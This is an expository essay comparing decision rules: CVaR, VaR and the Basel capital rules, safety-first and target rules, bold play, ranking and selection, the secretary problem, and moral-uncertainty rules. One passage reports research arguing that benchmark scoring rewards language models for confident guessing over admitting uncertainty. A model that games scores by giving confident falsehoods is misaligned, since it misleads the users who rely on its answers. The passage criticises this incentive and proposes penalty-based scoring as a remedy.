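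Cumulative prospect theory has a similar formula. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman developed it to describe how people actually choose. It measures outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and weights the two separately. *Reference-Dependent Utility Optimization for Goal-Oriented Communication Systems* (Vaidanis, Stavrou and Kountouris, 2026) uses the theory to divide capacity among a network's users.

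Tversky and Kahneman, like Buchak, applied the weights to the chance of doing at least as well as a given outcome, rather than to the probability of each separate outcome. Weighting separate outcomes can make an agent choose a dominated option. Suppose an option pays 100 or 101 with equal probability. If the agent squared each probability, it would score the option at about 50 and prefer a sure 99. Under Buchak's formula with r(p) = p², the option scores 100.25, so the agent prefers it to the sure 99.

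CVaR and Buchak's rule both violate the independence axiom, so the arguments for that axiom, including the one about abandoned plans, count against them.

### What CVaR leaves out

When α is 20%, option A would score 30 even if it paid a million in state 1. In the Allais lotteries, a 10% chance of $5 million and an 11% chance of $1 million both have a CVaR of zero at α = 5%, so an agent that considers only CVaR would pay nothing for either.

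A regulator might accept this, because its task is to limit losses and the bank's owners can look after the gains. An agent that cares about both can maximise its expected payoff among the options whose CVaR meets some minimum. In the four-option example, it would choose C if the minimum were 40 and A if the minimum were 25.

Another remedy is to average CVaR with the expected payoff. With equal weights and α at 20%, C scores 57, D 52, A 47.5 and B 43.4. If A's payoff in state 1 rose from 130 to 200, A's score would rise to 58 and the agent would switch to it. The combined score is still coherent, and it corresponds to a function r that rises everywhere, so a better payoff in any state raises the score. But the agent now has to choose the weight as well as α.

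### Choosing α

The definition of CVaR does not specify α, and different values can lead to different choices. Applying expected utility in effect sets α to 1, which the independence axiom gives an agent a reason to do, but no comparable argument favours setting α to 5% rather than 4%.

The agent may not need an exact value of α. C is the best of the four options for every α between 12.5% and 91%, so agents with very different attitudes to risk would all choose it. The dual form also gives α a more concrete meaning when the probabilities are uncertain. An agent that thinks any state could be up to five times as likely as it has estimated should set α to 20%.

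The agent can also average CVaR over many values of α, which removes the sharp cut-off between cases that count fully and cases that don't count at all. Buchak's r(p) = p² does this, weighting each α in proportion to its size. But the agent must then choose a curve of weights instead of a single α, and that choice is also arbitrary.

### Estimating the tail

A year has about 250 trading days, so the worst 2.5% is about six days. A CVaR estimate from one year's data averages those six results, and one extreme day can dominate it. Suppose a trading position loses 10,000 on one day in a thousand. These losses should lower its CVaR at 2.5% by 400. A given year has a 78% chance of containing no such day, and the estimate is then 400 too high. If the year contains one, that day alone lowers the estimate by about 1,600.

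VaR is easier to estimate because it doesn't depend on the size of the worst losses. That is a poor reason for an agent that cares about those losses to prefer VaR, since the estimate is more stable because it leaves out what the agent wants to know. The agent can instead estimate the losses by using a longer record, fitting a statistical model to the extreme cases, or adding scenarios that haven't happened yet. All three methods depend on assumptions about events with little evidence, so two competent analysts may reach quite different figures.

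VaR forecasts are also easier to check. If a bank's forecasts at the 1% level are right, its results should fall below them on about one day in a hundred, and a supervisor can count the days. In 2011 the statistician Tilmann Gneiting proved that no scoring rule can rank CVaR forecasts by accuracy the way squared error ranks forecasts of an average. This led some researchers to doubt whether anyone could test CVaR forecasts properly. Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel later showed that suitable scoring rules exist if the forecaster reports VaR and CVaR together.

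### The Basel Committee's change

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets minimum standards for banks, and national regulators write them into their own rules. Under its older standard, a bank that used its own models calculated the capital for its trading business from VaR at the 99% level, where α is 1%. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, the committee proposed replacing VaR with expected shortfall, or CVaR. It adopted the change in 2016, with a level of 97.5%, and revised the standard in 2019.

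The committee's main reason was that VaR doesn't measure the size of losses in the tail. Suppose a trader sells insurance against an event with a probability of 0.5%, collecting 1 in premiums and paying out 1,000 if the event happens. The position loses 4 on average, but its VaR at the 99% level is 1, so it looks like a riskless gain. Its expected shortfall at the 97.5% level is −199. A bank whose capital requirement depends on VaR has an incentive to take on such positions. VaR limits can also force many banks to sell at the same time.

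The committee lowered the level to 97.5% to keep the new requirement close to the old one in ordinary conditions. If returns follow a normal distribution, expected shortfall, the average of the worst 2.5% of returns, is 2.34 standard deviations below the mean, and the 99% VaR is 2.33 below it. The gap widens when extreme losses are more common. Under a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has much heavier tails, expected shortfall is about 11% further below the mean than VaR.

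Banks must also base their expected shortfall on a period of severe market stress and allow more time for selling assets that are hard to sell. The committee kept VaR for checking the models. A trading desk loses permission to use its own model if, within a year, its daily losses exceed the 99% VaR on more than 12 days or the 97.5% VaR on more than 30 days. With a correct model, this would happen on about 3 days for the 99% VaR and 6 days for the 97.5% VaR.

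National regulators have been slow to apply the standard. Canada and Japan began applying it in 2024. In 2025 the European Commission postponed its start date to January 2027, and the UK regulator proposed waiting until January 2028 for banks that use their own models. In 2023 US regulators proposed adopting expected shortfall, but banks strongly opposed the change. As a result, VaR still determines much of the trading capital of large banks in New York, London and Frankfurt in 2026.

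## Maximising the chance of reaching a target

In 1952 the economist A. D. Roy proposed a rule, which he called safety first, for investors who want above all to avoid disaster. The investor sets a disaster level, d, and chooses the option with the lowest probability of a payoff below d. That option is also the most likely to reach d, so safety first is the target rule, the reverse of VaR, with d as the target.

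### Roy's approximation

An investor rarely knows the whole distribution of a fund's returns. Roy assumed only that the investor could estimate the mean, m, and the standard deviation, σ. He then used Chebyshev's inequality, which states that a payoff lies k or more standard deviations from its mean with a probability of at most 1/k². If m is above d, any payoff at or below d lies at least (m − d)/σ standard deviations from the mean. Therefore

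P(X ≤ d) ≤ σ² / (m − d)².

The investor can't minimise the probability itself without knowing the distribution, but can minimise this upper limit by choosing the option with the highest (m − d)/σ.

Suppose fund 1 has a mean return of 8 and a standard deviation of 10, while fund 2 has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 4. The last two columns of the table assume normally distributed returns, for which Roy's ratio always ranks the funds correctly.

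| Disaster level d | Ratio for fund 1 | Ratio for fund 2 | Chance that fund 1 falls below d | Chance that fund 2 falls below d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | **1.25** | 21% | 11% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 31% | 31% |
| 4 | **0.4** | 0.25 | 34% | 40% |

An investor who only wants to avoid a loss chooses fund 2. One who insists on a return of at least 4 chooses fund 1, although its returns vary two and a half times as much, because fund 2's mean is only 1 above that floor and a return slightly below the mean could miss it. Raising the floor can therefore lead an investor to take more risk. If the investor needed 9, which is above both means, Chebyshev's inequality would no longer help. But if returns were normal, fund 1 would reach the target 46% of the time and fund 2 only 16%.

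The ratio can mislead when returns aren't normal, because the standard deviation counts returns above the mean as well as those below it. For example, a third fund that pays 33 with a probability of 4/29 and 4 otherwise has the same mean and standard deviation as fund 1. With d = 0 its ratio is therefore also 0.8, so Roy's approximation ranks it below fund 2, even though it never pays less than 4.

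A sharper version of the inequality gives the limit 1/(1 + k²), where k is Roy's ratio. Some distribution with the given mean and standard deviation reaches this limit, so Roy's approximation is a form of maximin. It minimises the chance of disaster under the worst distribution that fits the two estimates. For fund 2 with d = 0, that worst-case chance is 39%, compared with 11% if returns are normally distributed.

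### Bold play

Savage and the mathematician Lester Dubins studied a more extreme case, in which a gambler must reach a fixed sum by playing a game with the odds against them. On an American roulette wheel, 18 of the 38 pockets are red, and a winning bet on red pays its own amount. Suppose the gambler has 500, needs 1,000 and always bets the same amount, b. Siegrist, in *How to Gamble If You Must*, derives a formula for the chance of success, which in this case simplifies to

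1 / (1 + (q/p)^(500/b)),

where p is 18/38 and q is 20/38.

| Size of each bet | Chance of reaching 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 × 10⁻²³ |
| 10 | 0.5% |
| 50 | 26% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 250 | 45% |
| 500 | 47% |

The casino keeps an average of one nineteenth of every stake. A gambler who makes a single bet of 500 loses about 26 on average. One who bets 1 at a time places about 9,500 bets before the game ends and loses one nineteenth of that total on average, which is the entire 500.

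In bold play, the gambler bets everything or just enough to reach the goal, whichever is less. Someone with 750 would bet 250 and, after a loss, bet the remaining 500. This succeeds with probability p + qp, or 72%. Schweinsberg (2004), in *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*, recounts Dubins and Savage's theorem that no other strategy gives a higher chance of success when each even-money bet wins less than half the time. Bold play remains best even if the goal rises by a fixed percentage after every bet, as a debt might. In a favourable game, small bets are better. If red came up 20 times in 38, bets of 1 would be almost certain to double the gambler's money, while a single bet of everything would do so only 53% of the time.

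Bold play is not always best when the size of bets is limited. Suppose the goal is 1,000, the casino accepts no bet above 300, and the gambler has 490. If they bet 300 and lose, they have 190, and three wins in a row take them to 380, 680 and 980, short of the goal. If they bet 290 and lose, they have 200, and three wins take them to 400, 700 and 1,000. When the chance of winning each bet is low enough, the smaller first bet is better because the gambler may then need one fewer win. Schweinsberg proves that if the limit divided by the goal is an irrational number, then in any unfavourable game there are some starting sums for which another strategy is better than bold play.

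An agent that wanted the highest expected amount of money would not play roulette. Bold play makes sense only if 500 is hardly more useful to the gambler than nothing.

### Uncertain targets and expected utility

The target rule looks like a rival to expected utility, but Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996), in *Expected Utility Without Utility*, showed that the two coincide when the target is uncertain and independent of the payoff. Let X be the payoff and T the target. A payoff of x reaches the target with probability P(T ≤ x), which is the cumulative distribution function of T. If T is independent of X, learning the payoff reveals nothing about the target, so

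P(X ≥ T) = Σ P(X = x) × P(T ≤ x).

If we define the utility of x as u(x) = P(T ≤ x), the right-hand side is the expected utility of X.

The argument also works in reverse. An agent can rescale any continuous, increasing utility function on a limited range of payoffs to run from 0 to 1 without changing its choices. The rescaled function is the cumulative distribution function of some target. An agent can't do this over an unlimited range of payoffs if its utility function has no upper bound.

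When the target is uncertain, the best option can be one that is not the outright best for any fixed target, such as C in the four-option example. If the target is equally likely to be 50 or 60, C has a 95% chance of reaching it, compared with 90% for B, 50% for D and 30% for A. If the target is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 130, A has the best chance, at 50%, followed by C, B and D. Expected utility gives the same order, because the chance of reaching such a target rises in proportion to the payoff.

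Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, proved a similar result from Savage's axioms. An observer who sees only an agent's choices cannot tell whether the agent is maximising expected utility or the chance of reaching an uncertain target. They suggest that targets may be easier to think about, because a manager can estimate what a customer is likely to require without comparing differences in utility.

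On this reading, an agent is averse to risk when it thinks low targets are more likely than high ones, because each extra unit of payoff then adds less to its chance of success than the one before. If it expects a target close to its present wealth, it will be cautious about gains but take risks to avoid losses, a pattern that Kahneman and Tversky found in experiments. Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest that the target could represent, among other things, a threshold of ruin that the agent doesn't know exactly, or the value of walking away from the decision. They admit that none of their interpretations fully convinces them.

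Maximising the chance of reaching a fixed target is a special case of maximising expected utility, in which utility jumps from 0 to 1 at the target. Roy's original rule, unlike his approximation, therefore satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and arguments for those axioms are not objections to it. It is still an open question whether an agent should value outcomes this way. If the payoffs are already utilities, a fixed target conflicts with the preferences they represent. In the four-option example, a target of 61 selects B, although B's expected utility is 9.2 lower than A's.

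### Targets that depend on the same events

The equivalence fails if the target and the payoff depend on the same events. Bordley and LiCalzi give the example of an investor whose required return depends on inflation. Suppose inflation is equally likely to be 6% or 1%, and the investor needs a return at least 2 percentage points above inflation. One portfolio returns 8% when inflation is high and 4% when it is low, so it always meets the target. Another returns 4% when inflation is high and 8% when it is low, so it meets the target only half the time. Both portfolios have an even chance of returning 4% or 8%, so every utility function defined on these returns ranks them equally.

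The investor can solve this problem by subtracting inflation from the returns. The target is then always 2, and the investor can apply expected utility to the adjusted returns. Bordley and LiCalzi note that there is no general method for such conversions. Where none is available, they suggest that the agent set a separate target for each state, calculate the chance of reaching it, weight these chances by the probabilities of the states and add them up.

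Maximising the chance of reaching a target of this kind can even mean choosing an option that another stochastically dominates. *Relations Between Stochastic Orderings and Generalized Stochastic Precedence* (De Santis, Fantozzi and Spizzichino, 2013) gives an example that we can describe with five random numbers between 0 and 1. The target is the lower of the first two numbers. One option pays the higher of those two, so it always reaches the target. The other pays the highest of the remaining three. It stochastically dominates the first option, because the highest of three random numbers is more likely to exceed any given level than the higher of two. But it misses the target 10% of the time, when the first two numbers are the two largest of the five, so an agent that cares only about reaching the target should choose the first option.

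The target may also depend on the options themselves. Castagnoli and Li Calzi discuss an agent that lowers its target when its prospects improve. This behaviour could explain the Allais choices. Suppose winning $5 million would certainly meet the agent's target and winning nothing would certainly miss it. In the pair where neither lottery guarantees a prize, $1 million has a 90% chance of meeting the target. A 10% chance of $5 million then gives a 10% chance of success, compared with 9.9% for an 11% chance of $1 million. In the other pair, the agent lowers its target, so $1 million has a 95% chance of meeting it. The sure million then gives a 95% chance of success, compared with 94.55% for the gamble.

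Most people make these choices, but the explanation doesn't show that they are reasonable. An investor's needs rise with prices, but it is harder to see why an agent should need less because it happens to face better lotteries.

### When a fixed target is reasonable

A fixed target describes an agent's interests well if all outcomes below it are about equally bad and all outcomes above it are about equally good. For example, a factory owner who would lose their licence for exceeding a legal emissions limit may not care whether the factory exceeds it by 1% or 50%. The owner would care if the penalty were a fine that increased with the excess.

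Bankruptcy creates a similar threshold for a company's shareholders. Suppose a company owes 100 and has only 90. It could keep the 90 or put it into a project with a 25% chance of returning 110 and a 75% chance of returning nothing. If the company can't repay its debt, the shareholders get nothing, however large the shortfall, so they prefer the project. The lenders bear the shortfall, and would receive 90 if the company kept its money but only 25 on average from the project.

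Survival is the clearest example of a target. Roumasset (2023), in *Lexicographic Ordering and Loss Aversion among Low-Income Farmers*, argues that expected utility needs highly restrictive assumptions to explain poor farmers' choices, and proposes a rule called lexicographic safety first. Under rules of this type, the farmer first sets a maximum acceptable chance of disaster, then chooses the option with the highest expected income among those within that limit. If no option is within it, the farmer chooses the one with the lowest chance of disaster.

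Suppose a family needs an income of 40 and will accept a 10% chance of falling short. Its traditional rice brings in 50 in 95% of years and 30 in the rest. A new variety brings in 100 in 85% of years and 20 in the rest. The family grows the traditional rice, although the new variety earns much more on average. If a debt raises the income the family needs to 60, the traditional rice can never bring in enough, so the family switches to the new variety.

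Reluctance to try new crops is weak evidence for this theory, because ordinary risk aversion could also explain it. The predicted switch towards risk is more distinctive. In 1975 the economic historians Gavin Wright and Howard Kunreuther used it to explain why many small farmers in the American South moved from corn to cotton after the Civil War. They argued that these farmers could no longer meet their needs by growing food, so they gambled on a cash crop. Other historians disputed this explanation.

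Experiments with animals can test the prediction more directly. Suppose a bird can eat 8 seeds for certain or take an even chance of 0 or 16. If it needs 6 seeds to survive the night, it should take the 8, but if it needs 10, it can survive only by gambling. In 1980 the ecologist Thomas Caraco and his colleagues reported that yellow-eyed juncos tended to prefer a steady supply of seeds when they could expect to eat enough, and a variable supply with the same average when they could not. The biologist David Stephens soon developed a model in which the bird maximises Roy's ratio, with its overnight needs as the disaster level. Later experiments on other species have given mixed results.

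### The size of a miss

The main objection to a fixed target is that, like VaR, it ignores the size of a shortfall. An investor who only wants to avoid a loss should prefer a 4.9% chance of losing 1,000,000 to a 5% chance of losing 1.

The rule can also make an agent create large failures to reach its target more often. *Optimal Payoffs under State-dependent Preferences* (2013) describes the best strategy for an investor with a fixed budget and a fixed target as essentially all-or-nothing. Suppose an investor has 50 and wants 100 by the end of the year. The economy is equally likely to boom, stay steady or slump. For each state, the investor can buy a contract that pays 100 if that state occurs. The contract costs 20 for a boom, 30 for a steady economy and 50 for a slump. Buying the first two contracts gives the investor a two-thirds chance of reaching the target but leaves nothing in a slump.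 Buying half a contract of each type instead would guarantee 50.

Uncertainty about the target makes the rule less extreme. Suppose a family must choose between a sure income of 50 and an even chance of 60 or nothing. If it needs 60, it should take the gamble, because 50 is too little. But if it is equally likely to need 40, 45, 50, 55 or 60, the sure income has a 60% chance of being enough, while the gamble has only a 50% chance. An income just short of the highest target now has some value because it may meet a lower one. However, the family still gives no weight to how far its income falls below 40, so uncertainty about the target doesn't help when the harm keeps growing below that level.

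## Maximising the chance of picking the best option

An agent can also set its target at whatever the best available option would yield. It then maximises the probability of correct selection, which is the chance that it chooses the best option. Suppose there is a 60% chance that A is better than B by 2, and a 40% chance that B is better than A by 10. Choosing A gives the higher chance of being right. But A's expected opportunity cost, or average shortfall from the best option, is 0.4 × 10 = 4, while B's is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. An agent that maximises expected utility therefore chooses B.

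If the difference between two options has a symmetric distribution, such as a normal one, the option that is better on average is also more likely to be better, so the two rules agree. The rules can disagree when the distribution is asymmetric, as it is here.

Kim, Kim and Song (2022), in *Selection of the Most Probable Best*, note that the rule maximises expected utility for an agent that values the best option at 1 and every other option at 0. They mention its use in medicine, where analysts estimate the chance that each treatment is the most cost-effective. In 2001 the health economist Elisabeth Fenwick and her colleagues warned that the treatment most likely to be the most cost-effective may not have the highest expected benefit.

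### Ranking and selection

Statisticians compare the two measures in a field called ranking and selection. The agent wants the option with the highest mean payoff but can learn about the means only from noisy samples, such as field trials of crops or runs of a computer simulation.

Robert Bechhofer proposed the field's classic criterion in 1954. The agent chooses the smallest gap worth detecting, δ, and a tolerable chance of error. It then takes enough samples to keep the chance of error within that limit whenever the best option is at least δ better than all the others. Suppose the yields of two wheat varieties vary from plot to plot with a standard deviation of 1 tonne. To have a 95% chance of choosing the better variety when the gap is 0.5 tonnes, a farmer needs 2 × (1.645 / 0.5)², or about 22, plots of each. Halving δ raises this to 87 plots of each. If the true gap is only 0.1 tonnes,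 22 plots of each give a 63% chance of choosing correctly, but a mistake lowers the average yield by only 0.1 tonnes.

When the number of samples is fixed, the agent has to decide how to divide them among the options. Suppose a factory knows that its present machine makes 100 parts a day, and it has 100 days to test two rivals. The rivals in fact average 99 and 97 parts a day, with a standard deviation of 10. The factory will replace its machine if a rival averages more than 100 in the tests. We can approximate the chance of a mistake by adding up each rival's chance of averaging more than 100. To approximate the expected opportunity cost, we first multiply each chance by the number of parts a day the factory would lose by switching to that rival. The divisions that minimise each measure are as follows.

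| Objective | Days testing the 99-part machine | Days testing the 97-part machine | Chance of a mistake | Expected opportunity cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest chance of being right | 63 | 37 | 25% | 0.32 parts a day |
| Lowest expected opportunity cost | 47 | 53 | 26% | 0.29 parts a day |

The second objective gives more days to the worse machine because buying it would be three times as bad a mistake. In practice the factory doesn't know the gaps, so it would have to estimate them from early results and adjust the division of days as it went.

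The difference disappears as the budget grows. With 10,000 days, the 99-part machine gets about 90% of them under both objectives. The chance of each mistake shrinks exponentially with the number of samples, so a fixed difference in how bad the mistakes are eventually has little effect on how the samples are divided. Li, Gao and Shi (2022), in *Asymptotic Optimality of Myopic Ranking and Selection Procedures*, cite a proof that the same conditions are optimal for both measures in the limit. They also prove that three simple procedures, two aimed at the chance of being right and one at expected opportunity cost, all eventually divide the samples according to these conditions.

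Researchers still differ over which measure to use. *Learning with a Budget* (2026) treats maximising the chance of finding the best option as the natural aim when samples have different costs. *Box Thirding* (2026) also starts from the chance of missing the best option, but notes that researchers typically judge algorithms of this kind by expected opportunity cost, or simple regret. *A Simple and General Approach to top-k Selection* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) prefers expected opportunity cost for many tasks, because a big mistake can be far worse than a marginal one.

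The choice of objective may matter less than how well an algorithm samples. Goldberger and Rudi designed their method to minimise expected opportunity cost, then compared it with others that mostly aim to maximise the chance of being right. Across 48 simulated settings, none of the four strongest alternatives beat it by more than 0.2% on the chance of being right, and each did at least 5% worse in some settings.

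*Lookahead and Hybrid Sample Allocation Procedures for Multiple Attribute Selection Decisions* (Herrmann and Mehta, 2020) compares the two objectives directly. In one set of simulations, an agent had 180 measurements to choose among 12 options with three attributes each. It spread some measurements evenly, then chose each of the rest by looking one step ahead. One version aimed for the highest expected utility and the other for the highest chance of picking the best option. The table gives results from 200 runs for a risk-neutral agent that scored options by a weighted sum of their attributes.

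| Measurements spread evenly | Best option found: expected utility | Best option found: chance of being best | Average shortfall: expected utility | Average shortfall: chance of being best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 147 | **155** | 0.0072 | **0.0057** |
| 108 | **171** | 165 | **0.0021** | 0.0024 |
| 180 | **142** | 130 | **0.0073** | 0.0087 |

Trying to maximise the chance of picking the best option didn't reliably make the agent pick it more often. In the study's 48 comparisons, the version that maximised expected utility found the best option more often in 29 and less often in 16, with three ties. Most of the differences were small. How the agent sampled had a larger effect, because agents that looked ahead from the start often kept measuring the same attribute of the same option and never measured others.

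An agent that can buy as many samples as it likes also has to decide when to stop. Chick, Li and Hong (2026), in *Economics of Selection in Ranking & Selection*, argue that the tolerable chance of error should depend on the price of a sample, which can be tens of thousands of dollars per patient in a clinical trial. They add the cost of sampling to the expected opportunity cost and minimise the total. In their main example, one option pays a known 0 and the other has an unknown mean. Each observation of the second option costs 1 and has a standard deviation of 100,000. If the agent must fix the number of observations in advance, 416 gives the lowest worst-case total. The expected losses from a wrong choice would then be:

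| True gap between the options | Chance of choosing the wrong one | Expected opportunity cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 42% | 419 |
| 3,684 | 22.6% | 833 |
| 10,000 | 2% | 207 |

The loss is largest in the middle row. When the gap is smaller, mistakes are more common, but each one loses less. Adding 416 for the observations gives a total loss of 1,249. An agent that insisted on a 5% chance of error at this gap would be right more often but worse off, because it would need about 1,990 observations and its total loss would rise to about 2,180. If each observation added much less to the total, the same calculation would favour a larger sample and a lower chance of error.

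### The secretary problem

The secretary problem is the best-known puzzle about picking the best option. An employer interviews 100 candidates in random order and must accept or reject each one on the spot. The employer can rank the candidates seen so far but knows nothing about those still to come.

To maximise the chance of hiring the best candidate, the employer should reject the first 37 of the 100 and then accept the first one who is better than everyone before. The best candidate is equally likely to be in each position. If they are in position k, after the first 37, the employer hires them only if the best of the previous k − 1 candidates was among those 37, which has a probability of 37/(k − 1). Averaging over all 100 positions gives a 37% chance of success. With more candidates, both the share to reject and the chance of success approach 1/e, or about 37%.

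There is also a 37% chance that the best candidate is among the first 37. No later candidate can then be the best so far, so the employer has to hire the last one, whose average rank is 51. In the remaining 26% of cases, the employer hires someone other than the best, with an average rank of about 3. Over all cases, the average rank of the person hired is 20.

A different rule gives the lowest average rank for the person hired, counting the best candidate as 1. The mathematician Y. S. Chow and three colleagues found it in 1964. With many candidates, the employer rejects the first 26%, then accepts anyone who is the best so far. After 45% of the interviews, the employer also accepts the second best so far, after 56% the third best, and so on. The average rank of the person hired is never more than about 3.87, however many people apply. The chance of hiring the best candidate falls from 37%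 to about 25%.

The right number of candidates to reject at the start can also change when the employer cares about quality instead of rank. Suppose each candidate's quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the employer still learns only whether each one is the best so far. In 2006 the psychologist Neil Bearden showed that the number rejected at the start should be only about the square root of the total number of candidates. With 100 candidates, the average quality of the person hired is 0.90 if the employer rejects the first nine, compared with 0.80 if the employer rejects the first 37.

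### The chance of acting rightly

Ted Lockhart proposed a similar rule for people who are unsure which moral theory is true. In *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000), he suggested choosing the act most likely to be morally right. Later in the book he moved to a version that averages degrees of rightness, which requires a common scale for different theories.

Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman doubt that such a scale exists. One theory might measure acts by the happiness they produce, while another forbids lying whatever the consequences. Neither specifies how much happiness in the first matters as much as one lie in the second. In *In Defence of My Favourite Theory* (2014), they propose that the agent do what the theory it finds most credible permits. The agent then needs no common scale, because it never weighs one theory's verdict against another's.

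My Favourite Theory differs from Lockhart's first rule. Suppose an agent has 40% confidence in a theory that requires one act, and 30% in each of two theories that both require a second act. My Favourite Theory selects the first act, although the second has a 60% chance of being right.

The result also depends on how the agent counts theories. If it splits its favourite into two versions with 20% each, another theory becomes the favourite. Gustafsson and Torpman reply that the agent should treat two versions as one theory if it is certain it will never face a choice on which they disagree. But if it might face even one such choice, however minor, the versions count separately, and the favourite may change for every other choice too.

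A case Frank Jackson described in 1991 shows what can go wrong when an agent considers only the chance of being right. A doctor is treating a patient for a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it and the other will kill the patient, but the doctor can't tell which is which. The sensible choice is A, even though it is certain not to be the best option and B and C each have a 50% chance of being the best. If relief is worth 90, a cure 100 and death −1,000, A has an expected utility of 90, while B and C each have −450.

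We can construct the same case with uncertainty about moral theories instead of facts. Suppose two theories are equally credible, and both rate act A at 90. The first rates B at 100 and C at −1,000, and the second does the reverse. A is then certain to be wrong by a small amount, and Lockhart's first rule selects B or C. So it would not be enough for Lockhart to reply that his rule is about moral uncertainty, and that any sensible moral theory would tell a doctor who doesn't know the facts to choose A.

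Gustafsson and Torpman would object that we can't average these ratings without knowing how the two scales compare. But a very rough comparison is enough here, because A has the highest average whenever one unit on the second scale is worth between 1/109 and 109 units on the first. The agent needs a precise comparison only when the stakes are more evenly balanced.

### Preferences that run in a circle

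Comparing options by which is more likely to be better can also fail to produce a ranking. Suppose three dice are numbered 2-4-9, 1-6-8 and 3-5-7, with each number on two faces. Rolling the first two gives nine equally likely pairs. The first die wins in five of them, with a 9 against any number and with a 2 or a 4 against a 1. Similarly, 1-6-8 beats 3-5-7, and 3-5-7 beats 2-4-9, each with probability 5/9.

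An agent that always prefers the die more likely to win would swap 2-4-9 for 3-5-7, then 3-5-7 for 1-6-8, then 1-6-8 back to 2-4-9. An agent that maximises expected payoff would be indifferent between the dice, because each averages 5.

The agent can avoid the circle by comparing all three at once. The chance of rolling the highest number is 10/27 for 2-4-9, 10/27 for 1-6-8 and 7/27 for 3-5-7. But as in the four-option example, removing an option can change the order. Removing 1-6-8 moves 3-5-7 from last place to first. An agent whose payoffs depend only on its own number has no reason to change its mind when an option it doesn't want disappears. The change makes sense if the highest roll wins a prize, because the agent then has one fewer rival to beat.

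### Right-or-wrong grading

If an exam gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong or blank one, candidates have a reason to maximise their chance of being right. Guessing can't lower their score. Until 2016 the SAT, an American college entrance test, discouraged guessing by deducting a quarter of a point for each wrong answer to a question with five choices, so a random guess gained nothing on average.

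Adam Kalai and three colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that the same incentive affects language models, the programs behind chatbots. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers who want high scores on these tests therefore have a reason to train models to guess, even though a confident falsehood may harm a user more than no answer.

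Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold, t, in each question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for an error. A model with a probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point when t is 50%, 3 points when it is 75% and 9 points when it is 90%.

Results OpenAI published in 2025 show how much the scoring can matter. On a test of short factual questions, its o4-mini model answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly. A newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined to answer the rest. The older model scores higher if only correct answers count. With a penalty of one point for each wrong answer, it scores −51 per hundred questions and the newer one scores −4.

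The computer scientist Wei Xing replied that users might abandon a chatbot that often declined to answer, and that each answer would be more expensive if the chatbot had to estimate its own confidence. A penalty also works only if a model's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, since an overconfident model will answer when it shouldn't.

Later in 2025 the testing firm Artificial Analysis introduced AA-Omniscience, a 6,000-question test that deducts as many points for a wrong answer as it awards for a correct one. Only three models scored above zero in the first published results, so most gave more wrong answers than correct ones.

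### When only being right matters

Maximising the chance of being right is sound when all errors are equally bad. If each error causes a loss of L, the expected loss is L multiplied by the chance of error, so the most probable answer minimises it. This may apply to a machine that reads house numbers on envelopes, if every misdirected letter costs the same to return. If the machine could pass unclear envelopes to a clerk, it would need a different rule, because it would have to compare the cost of an error with the cost of the clerk's time.

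The rule is also sound when only the best option has any value. Someone who has one attempt at opening a safe should enter the most likely combination, because a number that is wrong by one digit is no better than any other wrong number. Similarly, in a contest with a single prize, an architect should submit a bold design with a 10% chance of winning rather than a cautious one that is sure to come second, unless second place is worth something too. If several architects are partners who will share the prize, they should maximise the chance that any of them wins.

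## Whether the rules stay consistent over time

Many decisions come in stages. A doctor, for example, orders a test and then chooses a treatment. An agent can plan the whole sequence at the start, but it chooses again at each stage. It is dynamically consistent if, at later stages, it still wants to follow the plan it judged best at the start.

An agent that maximises expected utility is consistent over time because the value of a plan is a weighted average of the values of its branches. Improving any branch improves the plan, so the best plan includes the best choice at every stage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1988 proof by the economist Peter Hammond that agents with other rules must either be inconsistent over time or give up consequentialism, the principle of choosing only by what can still happen.

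### A reversal under CVaR

Suppose an agent maximises CVaR with α at 50%, which is the average payoff in the worst half of cases. A fair coin toss pays 100 on heads. On tails, the agent chooses between 40 for sure and a second toss that pays 100 or 20.

| Choice on tails | Worst half of cases before the first toss | CVaR before the first toss | CVaR after tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second toss | 25% at 20, 25% at 100 | **60** | 20 |
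| Sure 40 | 50% at 40 | 40 | **40** |

The agent plans to gamble if the first toss lands tails, but after tails it prefers the sure 40. The rule ignores the best half of the distribution. Before the first toss, the 100 on heads fills that half, so both outcomes of the gamble count, and the agent compares their average of 60 with the sure 40. After tails, that 100 is no longer possible. A win on the second toss now fills the ignored half, so the agent compares only the 20 from losing with the sure 40.

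An agent that doesn't foresee its change of mind can lose money whatever happens. Suppose it will get 100 on heads and the sure 40 on tails, unless it pays to swap the 40 for the gamble. It would pay 1 before the first toss to make the swap and, after tails, another 1 to reverse it. It ends up with 99 on heads or 38 on tails, when it could have had 100 or 40 by paying nothing.

Other rules can reverse too. An agent that maximises VaR with α at 40% plans to gamble, because that plan has a 75% chance of reaching 100, but takes the 40 after tails. Buchak's rule with r(p) = p² reverses if the sure payment is 41 instead of 40. Maximin selects the sure payment both times, because a plan's worst payoff is the lowest of the worst payoffs on its branches.

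### When news widens the range of probabilities

Under maxmin expected utility, what an agent learns can reverse its preferences. The earlier urn holds 100 balls, of which between 40 and 60 are black and the rest are red, and the prize is worth 1. A bet on either colour is worth 0.4, but a bet on a colour chosen by a fair coin is worth 0.5.

Once the agent sees the coin, it holds a bet on a particular colour. The bet's chance of winning was exactly 50%, but now it could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, so the agent values the bet at only 0.4 whichever way the coin landed. If someone then offers 0.45 for the bet, the agent will sell, although it would have refused before the toss. An agent that foresaw the offer would pay up to 0.05 not to see the coin.

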